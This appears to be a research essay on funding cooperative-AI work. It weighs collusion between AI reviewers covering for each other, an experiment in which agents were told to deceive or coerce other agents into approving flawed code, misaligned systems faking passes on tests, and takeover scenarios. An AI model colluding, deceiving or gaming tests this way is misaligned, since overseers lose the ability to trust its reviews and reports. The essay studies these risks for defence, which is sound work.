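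AI systems that share a goal may have no reason to compete, so they could collude without first overcoming a rivalry, as people usually imagine colluders doing. For example, two AI reviewers that share the goal of gaining more freedom from human control could approve each other's code without a bargain or a threat.

When two AI agents review each other's work, there is no competitive price to compare with. If they approve 95% of each other's work, they may be covering for each other, or the work may be good. Overseers could create a benchmark by planting faults. If each reviewer catches 80% of planted faults in work by strangers but only 30% in work by the other, the overseers have reason to worry. This test measures harm to the people who rely on the reviews, which a measure of how closely the agents coordinate would miss.

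### Threats between AI agents

The Cooperative AI Foundation gave its first early-career grant, worth 639,830 Swedish kronor, to Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. The project, planned for 2025–2026, aims to develop practical measures of AI systems' coercive capabilities and to model the risks at different levels of capability.

Hatz has since co-authored an experiment on the subject, *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026), although the paper does not mention the grant. The researchers had one AI agent ask another to approve something it should reject, such as code with a security flaw. They told the first agent to use persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, they gave it tools that could penalize the other agent or put a person in the scenario at risk.

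Telling an agent to deceive raised the approval rate by 31 percentage points on average, compared with 19 for persuasion and 6 for coercion. Some of this increase came from these agents being able to try again after a refusal, which agents in the comparison runs could not do. The threats may have contributed very little. Approving agents never gave a threat as their reason, and the models that threatened most won approval no more often than Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never made threats.

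Coercion had a larger effect when two agents were scheduling a meeting. The agent told to coerce got its preferred time in 54% of runs, compared with about 3% in ordinary negotiations, but another 45% of runs ended with no meeting.

The small effect on approvals is reassuring about the threats that today's models make in conversation, but it is weaker evidence about a system that controls something its rival needs. Smith and colleagues also warn that they studied only pairs of agents, so their results don't cover pressure from many at once.

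### When a test becomes a target

Measuring a skill may not be safe in every scenario. A test does not itself make an AI system more capable, but developers use tests to decide what to improve. Mukobi and colleagues hoped their benchmark, Welfare Diplomacy, would lead to rapid improvements in cooperative skill, as earlier benchmarks had for general capabilities. The Cooperative AI Foundation has since granted $150,974 to a New York University project on agents that adapt quickly to unfamiliar partners, with Welfare Diplomacy as the test.

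Like the rest of cooperation research, such improvements could be beneficial or harmful overall. The 2023 models were easy to exploit because they failed to organise a defence against attackers. Training them to score better would teach them to punish defectors together, and misaligned systems could use the same skill to punish informers.

One reply is to restrict who gets the test, as the Center on Long-Term Risk plans to do with its benchmark on safe Pareto improvements. Evaluators could also publish only the overall results of coercion tests. Smith and colleagues released their code and data, which lets others check and extend the work but also lets anyone who wants a more coercive agent use the test to score its attempts. Since coercion was weak in their test, the risk is probably small for now. It would be larger with a test that reliably distinguished effective threats from ineffective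 ones.

Researchers can also choose measures that would do good even if models were trained on them. In *Capability Is Not Propensity*, Shah, Kartik and Karkar (2026) asked seven models for help in ten invented local disputes, such as where to put a homeless shelter. They compared requests for honest advocacy with requests for the sharpest possible framing, brief caveats and less space for opponents' concerns. The second kind of request raised manipulation by 1.17 points and lowered respect for dissenting views by 1.67 points on five-point scales.

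Claude Haiku refused or redirected every open request to fake a consensus, but its score for preserving dissent still fell from 5.0 to 2.8 under subtler pressure, so a test that used only open requests would have missed the drop. The evidence is limited because the test used ten invented disputes, scored mainly by another Claude model, but the design is promising. Training models to score better under pressure would make them harder to use for manipulation, which should help people no matter whom other AI systems serve.

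Welfare Diplomacy could become a better target in a similar way, by adding a population that controls no army and has no vote in the players' agreements, and reporting its welfare separately. Players would then lose marks for a peace that made this population worse off. However, a system rewarded for protecting people in the game might not protect people outside it.

### Tests that a system can recognise

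Smith and colleagues did not control for whether models recognised the test, which they note could bias results in either direction. A model that recognises the test might behave better because of its safety training, or worse because it realises that nobody can get hurt. *Coercion and deception in AI to AI management*, a 2026 study by the group Compassion in Machine Learning, put models in charge of a subordinate that refused to do a task. Describing the two as manager and subordinate instead of equals made every non-Anthropic model more coercive, but also made models more likely to suspect a test. Some of the extra coercion may therefore be a reaction to an artificial situation.

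Deliberate pretence matters more for deciding what to fund. In the example where the aligned and misaligned scenarios are equally likely, a perfect test was worth 1.5 units. Its value falls to 0.75 if misaligned systems pass it half the time, and to zero if they always pass. A test they always pass can also do harm if people trust it. When the chance of the aligned scenario is only 10%, funders would do best to hold back, and if they go ahead because a system passed, people lose 1.5 units on average.

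Bad results are more informative than good ones, because a misaligned system has an obvious reason to hide its skill at coercion and much less reason to fake it. Funders could stop work after a failed test without taking a pass as sufficient reason to continue. Researchers can also study systems already in use, as economists did with pricing algorithms at German petrol stations. An algorithm cannot adjust its behaviour to a study that begins after it has set its prices, but the study also comes too late for customers who have paid those prices.

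### Losing useful cooperation

Better ways to detect and prevent collusion could also hurt people if AI systems are aligned. Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting the data that competing firms share and encouraging them to use different algorithms. Both measures could keep prices down, but two AI systems that run neighbouring power grids may fail to prevent a blackout if they cannot share data.

If most cooperation is harmless, even an accurate detector of harmful cooperation will often be wrong when it flags something. Suppose AI systems make 1,000 agreements, 40 of which harm outsiders. A detector that catches 80% of the harmful agreements and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 32 harmful agreements and 48 harmless ones. Overseers who cancel everything it flags will therefore cancel more harmless agreements than harmful ones. That could still be worthwhile if the harmful agreements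 would do much more damage than losing the harmless ones. If a person reviews the 80 flagged agreements first, overseers can cancel most of the harmful ones and keep most of the harmless ones.

It also makes sense to apply the strictest rules where people already rely on independence, as with bidders in an auction or AI systems that check one another's work. Elsewhere, separating AI systems can be dangerous. The sepsis teams did badly largely because each agent kept to its own task and left overall safety to others. Adding a group chat did not reliably help, but Srinivasan and colleagues closed most of the gap by having the manager write down the safety requirements and give one agent the authority to change anyone's work to meet them. A rule against agents interfering with one another would have prevented that solution.

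## Whether a mix of research directions can be positive in every scenario

Each of the six proposals could harm people in at least one scenario. But a funder can support several at once, and may be able to combine them so that the gains outweigh the losses in every scenario.

### The six proposals compared

The signs in this table are judgements about whether people would fare better or worse if researchers pursued the proposal than if nobody did. "Unclear" means the evidence could support either sign.

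| Proposal | Aligned | Misaligned | Mixed | Main way of backfiring | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fund broadly beneficial capabilities | Positive | Unclear | Unclear | The chosen skills help AI systems collude | Weak: nobody can yet sort the skills reliably |
| Put human–AI cooperation first | Positive | Unclear | Probably positive | AI systems get better at manipulating people | Moderate: studies with real people, mostly on limited tasks |
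| Keep commitment tools under human control | Slightly negative | Positive while control lasts | Unclear | Slow approval handicaps the systems that serve people | Weak: proofs and simulations about very simple programs |
| Make safe Pareto improvements the default | Positive | Unclear | Unclear | The winner of a bloodless conflict is stronger | Strong proofs under strict assumptions, few tests |
| Avoid training AI systems to be spiteful | Slightly positive | Probably positive | Unclear | Misaligned systems find it easier to make pacts | Weak on spite, better on how training changes character |
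| Measure before improving | Positive | Probably positive | Probably positive | Developers train on the tests, or people trust a false pass | Good on games and markets, poor on alignment |

Human control of commitment tools is the only proposal likely to cause a loss if AI systems are aligned, because the systems would have to wait for approval to use tools they would otherwise use without it. Measurement rates best across the scenarios, but it cannot replace the other five proposals, because a test helps people only if it changes what somebody builds, funds or allows.

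Most of the unclear entries come from disagreement about whether people gain or lose when misaligned AI systems fight, and about whether skills that prevent wars would also protect conspiracies. Until someone settles these questions, nobody can put reliable numbers in the table, but invented numbers can still show what a successful mix would require.

### How two risky directions can offset each other

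Suppose direction X is worth +12 units to people if AI systems are aligned and −3 if they are not, like the cooperation research in the first section's example. Direction Y is worth −2 and +4. It resembles human control of commitment tools, which delays some good deals but blocks some harmful pacts. If X receives a share x of the budget and Y receives the rest, the mix is worth:

- aligned: 12x − 2(1 − x) = 14x − 2
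- misaligned: −3x + 4(1 − x) = 4 − 7x

The aligned total is positive if x is above 1/7, and the misaligned total is positive if x is below 4/7. So any share for X between about 14% and 57% benefits people in both scenarios, although each direction alone would harm people in one of them.

| Share for X | Value if aligned | Value if misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | +4 |
| 2/7 | +2 | +2 |
| 1/2 | +5 | +0.5 |
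| 1 | +12 | −3 |

Now add the mixed scenario, and suppose X and Y are each worth −1 there. X might make it easier for misaligned systems to form a pact against the system that serves people, while Y might slow that system down. Every mix of X and Y is then worth −1 there too, so no mix is positive in every scenario.

A third direction, Z, can solve the problem. Suppose it helps the systems that serve people to detect pacts against them, and is worth +3 in the mixed scenario and 0 in the other two. With 35% of the budget for X, 35% for Y and 30% for Z, the totals are:

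- aligned: 0.35 × 12 − 0.35 × 2 = 3.5
- misaligned: −0.35 × 3 + 0.35 × 4 = 0.35
- mixed: −0.35 − 0.35 + 0.30 × 3 = 0.2

To be positive in every scenario, a mix must give Z more than a quarter of the budget and X between 1/7 and 4/7 of what remains after Z. The largest gain a funder can guarantee in all three scenarios is 1 unit, which comes from giving half the budget to Z, 1/7 to X and 5/14 to Y.

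The essay *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* applies the same idea to charity. A donor can sometimes choose a portfolio that looks good from every worldview they find plausible, even if each part looks harmful from one of them. In one example, a health programme's effects on animals are so uncertain that its overall value could be positive or negative, so a donor might also fund a project that reliably helps animals.

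### When such a mix exists

A result in game theory, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, gives the general condition. Let v(d, s) be the value of direction d in scenario s, w(d) the share of the budget for direction d, and p(s) the probability of scenario s. The theorem implies that

max over w of min over s of Σ w(d) v(d, s) = min over p of max over d of Σ p(s) v(d, s)

where the sum on the left runs over directions and the sum on the right over scenarios. The left side is the largest gain that a mix can guarantee in every scenario. The right side is the expected value of the best single direction under the least favourable probabilities. It follows that **a mix with a gain in every scenario exists exactly when, for every assignment of probabilities to the scenarios, some direction has positive expected value**.

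If a mix gains in every scenario, its expected value is positive whatever the scenarios' probabilities. That expected value is an average over the directions in the mix, so for any given probabilities, at least one direction must also have positive expected value. The theorem gives the converse, which is harder to show. If every set of probabilities makes at least one direction worth funding, even if it isn't always the same one, then a single mix gains in every scenario.

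With only the aligned and misaligned scenarios, X has positive expected value if the chance of the aligned scenario is above 20%, and Y does if that chance is below about 67%. Every forecast meets at least one of these conditions, so some mix of X and Y is positive in both scenarios. The least favourable forecast is a one-in-three chance of alignment, at which X and Y each have an expected value of 2 units. This is also the most that a mix can guarantee.

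If Y were worth only +0.4 in the misaligned scenario, it would have positive expected value only when the chance of alignment was below about 17%. At 18%, both directions would have negative expected value, and so would any mix of them. A funder who finds such a forecast needs to add a direction that does well under it.

### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculation assumes that the funder knows the values. Suppose that in the misaligned scenario X is worth −6 instead of −3, and Y is worth +1 instead of +4. Errors of three units are small when people disagree about whether the research helps or harms. The misaligned total becomes 1 − 7x, so X's share must be below 1/7. But people gain in the aligned scenario only if X's share is above 1/7, so no mix is positive in both scenarios.

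The effects also have to add up in proportion to spending. *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* makes this assumption because it is roughly true for small donors. Diminishing returns would be a separate reason to spread the money. Returns can also increase with scale, as when a project needs a team of ten and a 30% share of the budget pays for only three people.

Research directions can also affect one another. Research on safe Pareto improvements may achieve little without tools for making commitments, and tools that make AI systems transparent to each other may strengthen the pressure towards spite. The mix of X, Y and Z gains only 0.2 units in the mixed scenario, so a harmful interaction of 0.3 units would turn that gain into a loss.

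Finally, the list of scenarios has to be complete, and each scenario has to be narrow enough for one number to describe it. Y's +4 in the misaligned scenario might be an average of +12 in worlds where human control holds and −4 in worlds where AI systems take over the controls. If X is worth −3 in both kinds of world, every mix of X and Y harms people in the second kind, even if the mix has a positive average across the misaligned scenario. Dividing scenarios more finely can only make the requirement harder to meet, and if the division is fine enough, almost any action does harm in some scenario.

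### Futures that nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, defends what he calls the unawareness argument. People have not thought of most of the ways the distant future could go, and the possibilities they have missed may determine whether an action does more good than harm. They can add a "catch-all" possibility to represent everything they have missed, but then have to decide how good or bad each project would be in that case.

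DiGiovanni rejects the assumption that the unknown benefits and harms cancel out, because people do not discover possibilities at random. They notice the ones that interest them or that their friends discuss. For example, someone campaigning for the welfare of digital minds might realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help misaligned ones take over. The campaigner should probably become more pessimistic about the campaign's undiscovered effects too, but there is no principled way to decide by how much.

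DiGiovanni concludes that people should use a range of probability assignments instead of a single one, and should call one strategy better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them. The minimax condition is closely related, because a mix that gains in every scenario has positive expected value under any probabilities. Such a mix would count as better than doing nothing if the list of scenarios were complete and the values correct.

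The catch-all removes this guarantee. Suppose a mix is worth 1 unit in each of the three scenarios, but there is a 20% chance of a future that nobody has described, where the mix could be worth anything from −5 to +5. Its expected value is then between −0.2 and +1.8. It would be certain to be positive only if the chance of such a future were below one in six.

The values of familiar scenarios may be just as uncertain. DiGiovanni considers research on AI control, which tries to prevent AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned. In one of his calculations, this research lowers the chance that rogue AI permanently shapes the future by 2 percentage points and raises the chance that benevolent humans do so by 1 point. It raises expected value by 0.0058 if the rogue-AI future is worth 0.7 and the benevolent human future 2.0, but lowers it by 0.0122 if the benevolent human future is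 worth only 0.2. He calls the inputs wild guesses and thinks choosing between them would be arbitrary.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* replies that people can have good practical reasons to prefer an action even if its expected value is not robustly better. It recommends giving more weight to simple, robust arguments, as most people already do, because each extra step in an argument is another chance to be wrong. DiGiovanni accepts that any one complicated effect is unlikely, but argues that there may be a great many such effects and sees no reason to expect them to cancel out.

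Experience might also reduce the problem. A chess beginner who sees how to win a pawn may discover that the move loses a more valuable piece. Such surprises become rarer with practice, so a strong player can trust first impressions more. Research on AI cooperation is still at the beginner's stage, where people keep finding considerations that reverse the apparent value of a project. For example, transparency looked like a way to build trust until researchers showed that it could also help AI systems collude.

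The unawareness argument applies most strongly to people who want to benefit all sentient beings over the whole future. DiGiovanni accepts that people can often predict the results of actions with local aims. The invented values for X, Y and Z count only what happens to people, and a funder could restrict them further to the next twenty years. That would remove many unknowns, such as how space colonisation would go, but powerful misaligned AI systems would still be unfamiliar.

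### Setting aside what nobody can judge

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) develop a way to act despite this uncertainty by setting aside, or "bracketing", the effects one is clueless about. Suppose a donor can save a child from malaria, worth 10 units, or grant a sick child's wish, worth 1. Either donation might also affect the distant future, which is worth −100 if people run out of resources and +50 if they do not. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but somewhere between 30% and 80% if the donor saves the child, because population growth could have many effects.

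Granting the wish has an expected value of 1 − 30 + 35 = 6. Saving the child has an expected value between −60 and +15, so expected value doesn't determine which is better. If the donor sets aside the distant future, saving the child is worth 10 and granting the wish is worth 1, so the donor should save the child.

The simplest version of bracketing considers one beneficiary at a time, and it can give plainly bad advice. Suppose option A gives 1 unit to Ann and 10 units to either Ben or Cara, while option B gives 20 units to whichever of Ben and Cara gets nothing under A. Option B produces 20 units in total and A only 11. But nobody knows which of the two would benefit under which option, so nobody can say which option is better for Ben or for Cara. This version therefore sets both of them aside and chooses A because it is better for Ann.

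Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version that uses the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. Here the largest such group is all three people, so this version correctly chooses B.

Suppose research on detecting cartels among pricing agents would save customers 5 units over the next few years and have long-run effects anywhere between −50 and +50. Bracketing would support funding it. Bracketing would give less support to research on safe Pareto improvements, because the main benefits of that research would come from preventing wars between much more powerful systems. Kollin and colleagues likewise conclude that bracketing favours the near term over the distant future.

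The verdict depends heavily on how people divide up the effects. Kollin and colleagues suggest that one could bracket whole states of the world instead of beneficiaries. Suppose X's value in the misaligned scenario could be anywhere from −3 to +6. Setting that scenario aside leaves only the +12 from the aligned one, so all the money goes to X. But the funder could first divide the misaligned scenario into worlds where people benefit from conflict between AI systems and worlds where such conflict hurts them, with X worth −3 in the first and +6 in the second. The value in each is then clear, so there is nothing to set aside, and the funder again has to guess how likely each is. DiGiovanni raises a similar objection and adds that he still cares about the effects he cannot weigh.

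Bracketing can also rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A. Someone who followed such a ranking might keep trading until they had a worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues show that a natural extension of their theory to sequences of choices avoids this outcome.

A comment on Clifton's post *Bracketing cluelessness* raises a more practical problem. People who avoid everything they are clueless about may never learn about it. This matters for AI cooperation, where much of the value of measurement comes from finding out which research is harmful. A funder could reserve some money for studying that question, but would then be relying on more than bracketing.

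### A gain in every scenario or the highest average

A funder who trusts a forecast of how likely each scenario is doesn't need a mix. If the aligned and misaligned scenarios are equally likely, X is worth 4.5 units on average and Y is worth 1, so putting everything into X maximises expected value. The mix that guarantees 2 units in both scenarios is worth 2.5 units less on average than X alone. A less cautious mix, with just under 57% for X, still avoids a loss in either scenario and is worth almost 3 units on average.

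The guarantee is more valuable to people who disagree. Suppose one member of a funding committee puts the chance of alignment at 90% and another at 10%. The optimist expects Y to lose 1.4 units, and the pessimist expects X to lose 1.5. If they split the money evenly between X and Y, the optimist expects a gain of 4.55 and the pessimist a gain of 0.95. Both prefer this to funding nothing, and they don't have to agree about alignment first.

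However, if a mix must produce a gain in every scenario, even the least likely scenario can rule out every mix. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a future in which every direction loses 0.1 units. No mix can then pass, although that future lowers the average result by only 0.0001 units. The rule also rejects a mix however large its gains are in the other scenarios.

A limit on losses is more sensible. If the committee accepted a loss of up to 1 unit in the misaligned scenario, X could receive 5/7 of the budget. The mix would then be worth 8 units in the aligned scenario, and 3.5 on average if the two scenarios were equally likely. The limit should be strict for irreversible harm, such as people permanently losing control, and looser for losses that later work could repair.

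### Whether doing nothing is neutral

All these values compare a project with doing nothing, which counts as zero. But researchers who do not work on cooperation will do something else, and companies will keep building agents that negotiate, persuade and set prices. DiGiovanni points out that even saving the money has effects, because other donors might copy the decision and miss an urgent opportunity.

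Changing the baseline can turn a positive mix into a negative one. Suppose the same researchers would otherwise do work worth 3 units in both the aligned and misaligned scenarios. Compared with that work, the mix that guarantees 2 units is worth −1 in both. No mix of X and Y beats that work in both scenarios, because X's share would need to be above 5/14 for the aligned scenario and below 1/7 for the misaligned one.

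A small gain in both scenarios is also not necessarily better than a larger, riskier one. A project worth +1 in both scenarios is better than doing nothing, but not better than X in the aligned scenario. Someone who could not estimate how likely each scenario was would have no clear reason to prefer either project.

The comparison also depends on what other people fund. Suppose they already spend 80 units of money on X and 20 on Y, with the values of X and Y measured per 100 units spent. This spending is worth +9.2 to people if AI systems are aligned and −1.6 if they are not. If a new funder spends 50 units on Y, the totals become +8.2 and +0.4. The new grant fails the test on its own because it loses 1 unit of value in the aligned scenario, but it makes the whole field's work positive in both scenarios. If companies are already paying for most of the work that resembles X, charities should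 probably judge the whole field's mix instead of balancing their own grants.

### Working on alignment first

The most obvious alternative use of the money is alignment research. In 2021, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch described a future in which companies run by AI systems trade ever faster. Each company's board would prefer to slow down, but tells its AI chief executive to consult the board less often because rival boards have done the same. The companies eventually use up farmland, water and oxygen that people need to survive. Critch thought an additional researcher's time was better spent on bargaining and cooperation than on aligning individual systems.

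Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the AI systems in this story are misaligned. An aligned chief executive would warn the board, and would work as hard to secure food and air for people as to build factories. He agreed that an aligned system would not automatically be good at bargaining, but he expected the problems between aligned systems to resemble the ones people already have with each other, so improving existing institutions would usually help more than technical work on groups of AI agents. Another participant added that aligned advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers, which are few enough to reach an agreement and strong enough to enforce it.

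Critch answered that companies already have strong reasons to make AI systems do what they want, so extra researchers would add less to that work. Christiano disagreed, because few people were working on alignment, new fields grow slowly, and customers may be happy with systems that only appear to do a good job.

War is a harder case for the view that alignment is enough. Suppose military leaders delegate to mostly aligned AI systems that are excellent at many tasks but bad at bargaining. The systems sincerely recommend automatic threats, the leaders agree, and a crisis escalates before anyone can intervene. Christiano's side of the debate doubted that leaders would give such incompetent systems irreversible control, and expected an AI system capable of running a war to foresee the danger. But leaders could wrongly infer from a system's success in other fields that it was also good at bargaining.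 Detecting that weakness in advance would require the kind of testing that cooperation researchers do.

Alignment research has no value in the budget arithmetic so far, because it changes how likely each scenario is rather than what happens within it. In the first section's example, people could expect 80 units in the aligned scenario and 5 in one version of the misaligned scenario. Raising the chance of alignment from 50% to 60% is therefore worth 0.1 × 75 = 7.5 units. X is worth 4.5 units at even odds, so alignment research is the better choice if the same money would raise the chance of alignment by more than 6 percentage points.

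Together, the two are worth 13.5 units, 1.5 more than the sum of their separate values, because alignment makes it more likely that better cooperation will serve people.

Alignment research can backfire too. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes a "dangerous valley", where an AI system is safe enough for its developer to release but not safe enough for the release to benefit society. Suppose a successful release benefits the developer and society by 10 units each, while a failure harms the developer by 20 and society by 200. At a 40% chance of failure, the developer expects to lose 2 units and waits. If alignment research cuts the chance to 20%, the developer expects to gain 4 and releases the system, but society expects to lose 32. The release benefits society on average only if the chance of failure is below about 5%.

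*Safeguarding the Safeguards* also points out that aligning a system with someone who wants to misuse it helps that person do harm. These are good reasons to combine alignment research with rules on when developers may release a system and who may control it, but they do not by themselves show that cooperation research is a better use of the money.

### Leaving conflict research to later AI systems

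Another option is to concentrate on alignment now and later ask aligned AI assistants how to prevent conflict, since they could probably do the research much faster than people. In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) recommend giving low priority to questions that can wait, and they accept that alignment research may be the better way to reduce conflict. But they think work on conflict deserves some AI safety funding because it is important and few people do it.

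How much research to leave to AI assistants depends on whether they will arrive in time. Suppose answering a question about bargaining is worth 10 units if the answer comes before the first major negotiation between AI systems. If there is a 70% chance that aligned assistants will find the answer by then, solving it now is worth 3 units, and if the chance is 20%, it is worth 8. In the misaligned scenario, trustworthy assistants may never arrive, and people may lose the chance to influence AI systems' preferences before those systems can help with research.

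Some questions are also hard to defer because the assistants' early decisions could cause harm. For example, an assistant might recommend an irreversible commitment before anyone has asked it to study the dangers of commitments. Clifton and colleagues therefore want researchers to write a manual for the people who will oversee the first aligned systems. It would explain how to train those systems to avoid cooperation failures, and might rule out some lines of thought altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences.

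Clifton and colleagues also prioritize training methods that do not create conflict-seeking preferences. Later AI assistants could not apply these methods to systems already trained. By contrast, a detailed theory of how two aligned superintelligences should divide a galaxy can probably wait.
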